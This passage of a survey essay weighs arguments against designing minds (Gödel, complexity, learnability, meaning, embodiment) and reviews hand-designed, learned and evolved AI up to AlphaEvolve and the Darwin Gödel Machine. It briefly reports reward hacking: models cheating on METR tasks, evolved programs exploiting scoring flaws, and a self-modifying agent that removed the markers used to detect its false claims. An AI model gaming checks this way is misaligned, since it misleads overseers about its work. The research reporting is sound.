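Lucas's argument is about competence, specifically in mathematics. It uses the idea of a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check every derivation. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot derive G". If the system derived G, it could also derive that such a derivation exists, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't derive G, which makes G true. Lucas argued from this in four steps:

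1. A machine that does arithmetic can produce only what some formal system derives.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine can't produce its G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

The third step is doubtful. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove that conditional too. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a full proof of Gödel's theorem. To go further than the machine and conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may know this about a few simple axioms, but a system that matched everything a human mathematician can do would be far too complicated to inspect.

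*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) records that Gödel, and later the philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticised an earlier argument of this type. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which is sympathetic to Lucas, mentions a 1967 critique by Paul Benacerraf, who concluded that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

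Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains. He believed the first but, unlike Lucas and Penrose, did not claim to have shown it.

Penrose added a subtler argument in 1994, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes in part. Suppose a mathematician assumes that her reasoning is exactly some system F. She trusts her reasoning, so she believes that F derives only truths. She believes the same of F′, which is F together with the assumption that she is F, so she concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't derive that sentence, although it should derive everything she can conclude from her assumption. Penrose inferred that she is not F, whatever F may be. Chalmers replied in 1995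 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. Any sufficiently capable reasoner with that certainty, whether human or machine, reaches the same contradiction.

Turing answered these arguments before Lucas made them. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes his reply that they assume a machine which never makes mistakes, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". The paper objects that a machine which errs at random is still subject to Gödel's result. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) likewise extends the result to machines that may correct their earlier answers, and concludes that anyone who thinks intelligence is computable must accept an absolute limit on human reason. Both points seem compatible with Turing's reply, which doesn't require machines to escape the limit, because people also make mistakes and have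 no guaranteed way past it.

Mathematicians also do much of their work outside any formal system. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) distinguishes proving a result from choosing the assumptions used to prove it. Choosing assumptions is informal and fallible, and the paper finds no reason why a machine couldn't do it too. Language models already work somewhat like this. They guess, assert falsehoods and revise, yet they have matched the best human scores in the Putnam competition and, in Patel's account, solved a famous open problem. These successes don't conflict with Gödel's theorem, but Lucas's argument gave no reason to expect them, and it doesn't identify any ordinary mathematics that machines will fail at.

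### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a broader argument from their book of 2022. They are strict materialists, so they don't claim that minds contain anything beyond physical processes. Their premises are about mathematics:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and keeps changing how its parts interact.
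2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have general intelligence.

They use ergodicity to support the second premise. In an ergodic process, the average of one case over a long enough time equals the average of many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100 and plays a hundred rounds, the expected average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

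Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic. A neural network learns from a sample of past situations, and statistical theory guarantees good performance only if future situations come from the same distribution. They say that human situations never do, so a network's success on past data doesn't guarantee that it will perform well in new situations.

However, a model may still succeed without such a guarantee. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two numbers describe it completely and any computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. People do this with brains shaped only by past situations and without a complete model of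 the world, so it's unclear why a machine would need one.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the real weather only in part. In the same year, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network trained on about forty years of weather records, which beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. It can't predict the weather three months ahead, but nobody else can either. A partial model can therefore be better than any human forecaster, and general competence may require only partial models of many things.

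Landgrebe and Smith also answer Deutsch's argument that a computer can emulate any physical object. They point out that his principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a designer who wants competence doesn't need a copy. They also call general machine intelligence mathematically impossible, yet here they allow that a simulation could exist in principle and claim only that people could never obtain the model. They similarly note that a theorem that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain doesn't show that training will find the right network, which leaves open whether training will succeed.

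They focus on flawed benchmarks when they discuss recent AI. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some published solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a newer, harder test, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released, compared with more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. But within months, OpenAI reported a score of about 56 per cent for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of that test's problems are public, so part of the gain may also come from memory.

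Landgrebe and Smith admit that a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. But they predict that new problems that machines can't be tuned for will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. If Patel's account of the open problem is right, one machine has already coped with such a case, because a solution nobody knew couldn't have been in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, unlike everyday life, has fixed rules. The failure of Kirgis and colleagues' agents on open-ended research tasks fits their view better.

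In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings accept much of the argument but think it defines "machine" too narrowly, as something whose outputs engineers intend and can predict. They imagine an inorganic civilisation that builds self-replicating cells out of carbon compounds, some of which drift to Earth and evolve into humans. Humans would then descend from artefacts, and Schulz and Hastings would call them machines. They consider this story very improbable, but it shows how an artificial lineage could become intelligent without anyone designing the result, so it supports the possibility of artificial minds but not of designing them.

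### Learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, allow that thinking is a form of computation and that a program for it exists. They claim to prove that nobody can find one by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has free and perfect data that pairs situations with things people might do in them. She may use any learning method, present or future. She needs a program that fits in her computer's memory and picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If people would do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, for example, chance is 1 per cent. She only has to succeed in some of her attempts.

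The proof shows that if Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could also solve an intractable puzzle, meaning one whose solving time grows unmanageably as the puzzle gets bigger. At size n = 100, an n³ method takes a million steps, while a 2^n method takes about 10^30. The solver of this puzzle gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no outputs, and a promise that either a small program predicts every output or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and has to decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given a standard assumption about computation. Dr Ingenia could feed the samples to her method as if they were human behaviour, then test the resulting program on new samples. If it beat chance, a perfect small program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, there would probably be none. Her method would therefore solve the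 intractable puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where the puzzle's samples are treated as samples of human behaviour. That step requires a method that works on almost any data, including the output of codes designed to be unpredictable, but Dr Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, a record of human chess moves contains almost no illegal ones. Guerzhoy adds that because the proof uses no facts about people, it would also show that no machine can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

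This also undermines the claim that the real problem must be harder than Dr Ingenia's. Perfect data make her task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with arbitrary data makes it harder. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour and a proof that learning it is hard. Showing that machines can't learn some small parts of that behaviour wouldn't be enough, because people may be unable to learn them either. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret, random, single-use key.

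Guerzhoy says that success in learning human behaviour depends on a learner's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it finds easily. He says nobody knows whether engineers can find biases good enough for general intelligence, and he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Children are some evidence that such biases are possible, since they learn how the people around them behave from far less data than Dr Ingenia has. But children's biases come from evolution, so their learning doesn't show that engineers can find equally good ones.

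Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail even their very low standard. This is hard to believe of language models. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a leading model of 2022 typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 14 per cent, while a blind guess among its 32,000 fragments would be right 0.003 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem allows success in simple situations and rules it out only as situations become more complex. But then engineers can't use the theorem to work out how complex a situation must be before learning fails. The theorem is also about resembling human behaviour, and a machine could be highly competent without doing so, as chess programs are.

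### Too complicated to understand

In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) writes that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated for anyone, including its designers, to understand. He gives no proof, but he cites a principle he credits to John von Neumann, that the simplest complete description of an organism is the organism itself. However, understanding something rarely requires a complete description. Engineers understand processors with billions of transistors because they divide each processor into units with known functions and can ignore a unit's internals when connecting it to others.

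Minds may not divide so neatly. Hillis (1996), in *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, describes a conventional engineering project in which one team would build a vision box and another a grammar box. The vision box would need a box for depth perception, which would need separate boxes for focus and for the difference between the two eyes' views. Tens of thousands of people would have to agree on how their boxes exchanged information, but the parts of a brain affect one another across such divisions. Hillis thought this approach could work in principle but would take three hundred years. With ten thousand people, that is 3 million years of labour, a thousand times Turing's estimate for writing the program by hand.

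Hillis was therefore making a practical argument, and he wanted to evolve the machine rather than design it, as he had evolved his sorting program. He saw no special danger in relying on a program that nobody could explain, since passengers already trust pilots whose brains nobody understands. Dyson reaches the same conclusion, and calls the possibility of building a mind without understanding it a loophole in his law.

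Language models fit both Dyson's law and its loophole, since their developers built them but can't explain most of what happens inside them. But they don't show that a competent machine must be hard to understand. Deep Blue's programmers understood their program quite well, and it beat the world chess champion. If people stop calling any system intelligent once they understand it, including a chess program, Dyson's law becomes true by definition. Researchers can also explain parts of a network by studying it after training, so a system its designers don't understand at first may become understandable later.

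The four arguments exclude very different things.

| Argument | What it would exclude if sound | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Every machine that follows an algorithm | For Penrose, a device that uses physical processes no computer can simulate |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Every intelligent program, however people made it | According to Schulz and Hastings, artefacts that evolve |
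| van Rooij and colleagues | Any reliable way to learn a human-like program from data | Competent programs that don't resemble people |
| Dyson and Hillis | Minds that their makers understand | Trained and evolved minds |

Only the last argument supports people such as Jurvetson and Hintze, who expect evolution to succeed where design fails. The arguments of Lucas and of Landgrebe and Smith would also rule out evolving a mind inside a computer, because the result would still be a program.

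### Thoughts without a history

A machine might pass every test of competence without having thoughts that are about anything. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of content gives a reason to suspect this of designed minds. She starts with biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what past hearts did that helped animals survive and pass hearts on. She explains meaning the same way. A honeybee dances at an angle that corresponds to the direction of nectar. Bees still dance because past dances helped them when the angle led them to nectar. A dance therefore means that there is nectar in that direction, even when the bee is wrong.

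On this theory, thoughts get their content from a history of selection. In Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson himself denied that it could recognise his friends, because it had never met them. By Millikan's theory it has no thoughts at all, because its brain states have no history of selection.

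Many philosophers take this as proof that the theory is wrong. Millikan accepts the result. David Papineau replies that the theory is about what thoughts actually are, much as chemistry says that water is H₂O, and that an imaginary case can't refute it. The example doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that under the theory, understanding doesn't depend on anything engineers can measure. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained language model, the two models would give the same answers. According to the theory, though, the randomly generated one would understand nothing, and no test of the two files could reveal the difference.

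For real models, the dispute is over whether training counts as a history of selection. If selection requires reproduction, as in the evolution of hearts, nobody can make a machine that understands without an evolutionary process. Fred Dretske, however, argued in 1988 that an internal state can also get its function from individual learning, when the learner keeps that state because of what it indicates. Justin Garson later proposed that functions arise wherever some parts outlast others because of what they do, as when a brain keeps useful synapses and loses others. Training resembles this, since a network's present weights depend on how earlier values affected its errors, although gradient descent doesn't keep some weights and discard others. It would seem arbitrary to count a child's learning but not a network's just because the network's procedure is more direct.

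If training counts, it is still unclear what a model's states are about. Developers first train a language model to predict text, so a state that responds to "Paris" might be about the word and not the city. A frog's visual signal is similarly ambiguous, since it might mean "fly" or just "small dark moving thing". Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that later training, in which people reward accurate answers, can connect a model's states to the world. Training on programming problems may also do so, because the reward depends on whether the program works.

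A mind that someone specified part by part would have no such history at first. Its parts would have functions only because its designer intended them to, as a tin-opener's parts do, and Searle would say that any meaning they had was borrowed. But if the machine then learned, its new states would acquire a history of their own. Swampman would be in the same position after a year of meeting people. On this reading, Millikan's theory doesn't rule out designing a mind that comes to understand things, though it would have to learn for a while first.

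Daniel Dennett challenges the assumption that understanding must be present from the start. In *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, he discusses his idea of "competence without comprehension". If evolution could begin with competence that lacked comprehension, a designer could begin with it too.

### Experience and living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects experience with being alive. He argues that a brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, and that its most basic predictions are about the body's condition, such as temperature and blood chemistry. These predictions help keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. He thinks emotions and the sense of being a self are what this regulation feels like from the inside. He also doubts that the brain's computation can be separated from its living material, because neurons have to maintain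 themselves while they signal. He concludes that present kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious however intelligent they become. He doesn't rule out conscious machines, and thinks they would be more plausible if they were more like living things.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes a related argument about agency, the ability to act for one's own purposes. An organism continually rebuilds its own parts, so some things are good or bad for it, and it has to work out for itself what matters in its surroundings. An algorithm works on a problem someone has already defined. Jaeger therefore considers real agency very unlikely in any system that merely runs algorithms. Raza (2015) argues in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI could get its own purposes only through Darwinian evolution, and that without it the machine would just carry out its creators' intentions.

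Raza's conclusion already looks too simple. Models have cheated on METR's programming tasks, so training without evolution can evidently produce behaviour that no creator asked for. Jaeger could reply that a model that games a test still doesn't care about the result, because it has nothing to lose. This seems fair, but it moves the argument from what machines do to whether anything matters to them. Systems with no metabolism already complete long programming tasks, so pursuing a goal effectively doesn't require a living body.

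Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of. Chalmers supports this by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change. If chips couldn't support experience, the person's experience would have to either fade while they sincerely went on reporting vivid colours, or vanish when a single neuron was replaced. Chalmers finds both very implausible. Seth objects that such chips may be impossible, since a neuron's response depends on its chemistry and energy supply, and a part that reproduced all of this would be close to a living cell. The disagreement is then about how much of a neuron a replacement must reproduce, which is also an issue for whole brain emulation.

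Sloman's *Evolution* (2011) offers a different functionalist reply based on software. A spelling checker runs on physical circuits, but nobody can define a spelling mistake in the language of physics. Sloman suggests that minds relate to brains in a similar way, and that a system that monitors its own virtual machinery could have some of the features that make consciousness seem mysterious. This may explain why people find consciousness hard to describe physically, but it doesn't show that a self-monitoring program would feel anything.

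Even if Seth and Jaeger are right, their arguments don't rule out all engineered minds. Engineers could try to build machines that maintain themselves, or use living material from the start. Schulz and Hastings mention DishBrain, a culture of about 800,000 human neurons that learned to play the video game Pong through electrical feedback. Its play was very limited and its cells were a product of evolution, but people built the system.

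Current systems' descriptions of themselves won't settle whether they have experiences, because the systems were trained on text in which people describe theirs, and a model without any experience could produce the same descriptions. Research on people may help more. Seth's view would gain support if experience disappeared whenever the brain stopped regulating the body, even while the rest of its processing continued. If experience survived, functionalists would have the better case, though they would still have to argue that what is true of neurons is also true of chips.

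## Experiments with hand design, learning and artificial evolution

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to make intelligent programs by writing knowledge into them by hand, training them on examples or experience, and evolving them artificially. Theory hasn't ruled out any of these methods, so their results are the best available evidence of what each can do.

### Knowledge written by hand

An expert system applies if-then rules that its developers write after questioning specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. In a test published in 1979, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's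 medical faculty.

Hand-designed systems could match experts in a narrow field, but keeping their rules up to date was much harder. From 1980, the computer maker DEC used a system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and estimated that it saved $25 million a year. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as products changed.

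The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down in formal logic, including obvious facts such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He estimated in 1986 that about 250,000 rules would be enough. By 2017 Cyc had about 25 million rules and assertions, which had taken more than a thousand person-years to produce. Lenat had hoped that it would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never became a general learner of that kind.

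Cyc is probably the closest anyone has come to Turing's first plan, which was to write the program directly and which he estimated would take 3,000 years of labour. Lenat's estimate of the number of rules Cyc needed was too low by a factor of at least a hundred, and nobody knows how many more it would have needed. One project isn't enough to show that the plan is hopeless, and a different formal language might have worked better.

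### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods which rely on human knowledge. He gives four cases:

- In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.
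- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- In vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method overtakes theirs by using more search or learning. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding knowledge seems the only way to improve, but over a longer period far more computing power becomes available.

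Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build only methods that can discover them. If he is right, engineers can design a learner but should not try to design what it will know. This approach is close to Turing's second plan, the child machine.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that the successful methods still contain much human ingenuity. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. Its designers built in the knowledge that a cat looks the same on the left as on the right. Sutton acknowledges this by naming convolution among the few ideas that survived, so the two disagree mostly about how much the remaining human contribution matters.

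Chess also supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features that people had chosen, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. Later events support him, however. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, added a small neural network to judge positions, and in 2024 they removed the last handwritten rules for judging them.

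The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply. All four of Sutton's cases have a clear score, such as a won game or a correctly recognised word. Search and learning have nothing to improve when nobody can say what counts as success. The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, so it is a generalisation from a period of very fast growth.

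### Evolving weights

Artificial evolution is also a general method that exploits computation. In an early example, published in 1990, Hillis evolved a sorting program on a machine with tens of thousands of processors. The program sorted sixteen numbers with 61 comparisons. The best human design, from 1969, needed 60.

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, allow a more direct comparison with gradient descent. The earlier network had a single weight of 1 and an error of 16. A copy with a weight of 1.1 has an error of 14.44, and a copy with a weight of 0.9 has an error of 17.64. Dividing the difference in error by the 0.2 between the weights gives a slope of −16, the same as calculus gave. Testing altered copies can therefore recover the slope without calculus.

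With many weights, the program adds random noise to all of them at once. Copy i has the weights w + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise and σ its size, and gets the score Fᵢ. After testing n copies, the program replaces w with

w + (α/nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

where α sets the size of the step. The weights move furthest towards the noise that scored best.

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With evolution strategies, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440. On 51 Atari video games, one hour of evolution strategies on 720 cores beat one day of a standard reinforcement learning method on 32 cores in 23 games and lost in 28. Total computing time was similar, at 720 and 768 core-hours. Evolution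 strategies needed three to ten times as much playing experience, but they did not require computing gradients, and the machines had to exchange little more than scores.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights, and presented the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Few researchers had expected random noise to work in networks that large. They tested only about thirty noisy copies at each step, which was probably enough because gradient descent had already trained the models on text, so that many different small changes would improve them. Later in 2025, another group trained a small language model from scratch with a related method, but it was far less capable than commercial models.

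It is debatable whether evolution strategies are a form of evolution. The copies vary, and the better ones have more influence, but none of them reproduces. The program merges them all into a single parent and then discards them. Under the definition of an evolutionary process used here, the method is closer to a noisy form of gradient descent.

### Evolving designs and learning rules

Evolution can also choose a network's layout while gradient descent sets the weights. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search. Each method tried 20,000 layouts on 450 graphics processors over about a week. The evolutionary method kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate of them with one change, trained the copy, and removed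 the oldest network. It found good layouts sooner than reinforcement learning, though the two ended at about the same accuracy, and both beat random search. An enlarged version of the best evolved layout correctly classified 83.9 per cent of ImageNet pictures, a record at the time.

Evolution's advantage over random search was small, however, because people had already restricted the search to arrangements of components that worked well. Also in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a carefully run random search did about as well as several leading methods of choosing network layouts. Much of the success of evolved networks is therefore due to the people who chose the options available to evolution.

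Real and colleagues removed most of this help in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They began with programs containing three empty functions, meant to set up memory, make predictions and learn from the results. Mutations added, removed or changed instructions, using about 65 basic mathematical operations. The programs had to tell two kinds of small images apart. Good programs were as rare as one in a trillion, so the system had to test thousands of candidates per second on every processor core.

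Evolution rediscovered linear models and then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. It later added refinements that people had also invented, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of test pictures correctly, against 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network. Evolution can therefore produce a learning method from arithmetic. However, people had chosen the three functions, the operations and the task, and the evolved method was much simpler than those in practical use.

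In 2023, Google researchers took the more practical approach of starting a similar search from AdamW, a standard human-designed form of gradient descent. The search produced Lion, which uses less memory than AdamW and did as well or better on many tasks. Starting from a good human design evidently makes the evolutionary search much easier.

### Language models that propose the variants

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model that has learned from a great deal of code can propose changes that are more likely to work, while an automatic score still decides which ones survive. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system of this kind:

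1. A person writes a scoring function, supplies a simple program, and marks the parts that may change.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of past programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model writes edits to the parent. A fast model makes most of the suggestions, and a stronger one makes fewer but better suggestions.
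4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, dropping failures early.
5. The program and its score go into the database, which keeps a variety of good programs, and the cycle begins again.

The language model does the job Turing gave to his experimenter, which makes the search much more efficient. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, needed millions of suggestions to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code, but AlphaEvolve needs only thousands to evolve hundreds of lines.

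AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The obvious way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and evolved that program through 15 mutations rather than evolving the method directly, so the result came from a combination of hand design, evolution and gradient descent.

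Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Most of the improvements they list are small. In eleven dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one so that all of them touch it, one more than the previous record.

At Google, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Engineers preferred it to a trained network partly because it is a formula short enough to read. Another evolved rule sped up an important part of Gemini's training software by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so AI was improving its own training, but the gain was far too small to sustain itself.

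Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses from the following year. In one, AlphaEvolve helped a network for planning the flow of electricity to find workable solutions over 88 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent. The company compiled the list itself and gives few details that outsiders could check. The system became generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an announcement that Google later updated (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

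People still do much of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, the experts needed many months to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), whose contributors include the mathematician Terence Tao, reports that evolved programs sometimes exploited flaws in the user's scoring program, or "fitness function", instead of solving the problem. AlphaEvolve cannot be used for tasks that cannot be scored automatically, such as those that need manual laboratory work.

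### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a person gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tries to improve itself. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

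The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. At each step it selects an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines its failures on a set of programming problems, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on 10 problems, and on more if it does well. Any copy that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

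After 80 steps and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its test problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. It had gained finer editing tools, and it made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. The gains carried over to other models and to Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, which matters because SWE-bench Verified has serious flaws.

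| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Language model in the test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | not the same for all agents' evolution and testing | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
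| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Two comparisons helped show which features mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, a bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed that agent.

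The Darwin Gödel Machine is an evolutionary process, since agents make altered copies of themselves and the better ones leave more copies. But a language model chose each alteration for a reason, and that model never changed. With the same evolved tools, agents scored 33 per cent using o3-mini and 59.5 per cent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the ability came from the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could retrain the model too. In a side experiment on reducing agents' false claims, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

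Several successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants as well as its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. The original system used fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of AlphaEvolve's open-source successors, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

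### What evolution adds to the hybrids

Novikov and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce equally good programs without evolution. On two tasks, they gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it could never build on earlier successes. The results were clearly worse, so accumulating improvements helps.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined how the improvements arise. They recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, in which four systems worked on mathematical and programming problems. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The final program was typically four to six generations removed from the first, so most of the steps went into branches that contributed nothing to the result.

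Many edits only adjusted numbers in a program. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with a standard automatic method, using just 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this tuning matched or beat the best score evolution reached by the end of the run. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to help.

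The hybrids appear to get new structure from the language model's occasional good proposals, and to use much of the remaining effort on tuning that could be done by methods that need less compute. This resembles the earlier finding about random search and network layouts. Pelleriti and colleagues used modest budgets and mostly smaller models, so longer runs with stronger models may depend more on evolution.

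### The parts of a language model

The language models in these hybrids are themselves trained by gradient descent. The code that people write to define and train such a model can be short. For example, nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has two main files of about 300 lines each. It can train a model equivalent to the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on eight graphics processors.

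| Part | Who or what sets it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the network | People | About 300 lines of code |
| Objective (predict the next piece of text) and training procedure | People | About 300 lines of code |
| Training text | Millions of writers, with developers selecting | About 9 billion pieces of text |
| Weights | Gradient descent | 124 million numbers |

At 40 characters a line, nanoGPT's code is about 200,000 bits long, while the weights take up about 2 billion. The developer writes about one ten-thousandth as much as the training procedure produces, not counting the general-purpose software that nanoGPT relies on. Leading commercial models have much longer code and far more weights, and their developers also add examples and rewards in later stages of training.

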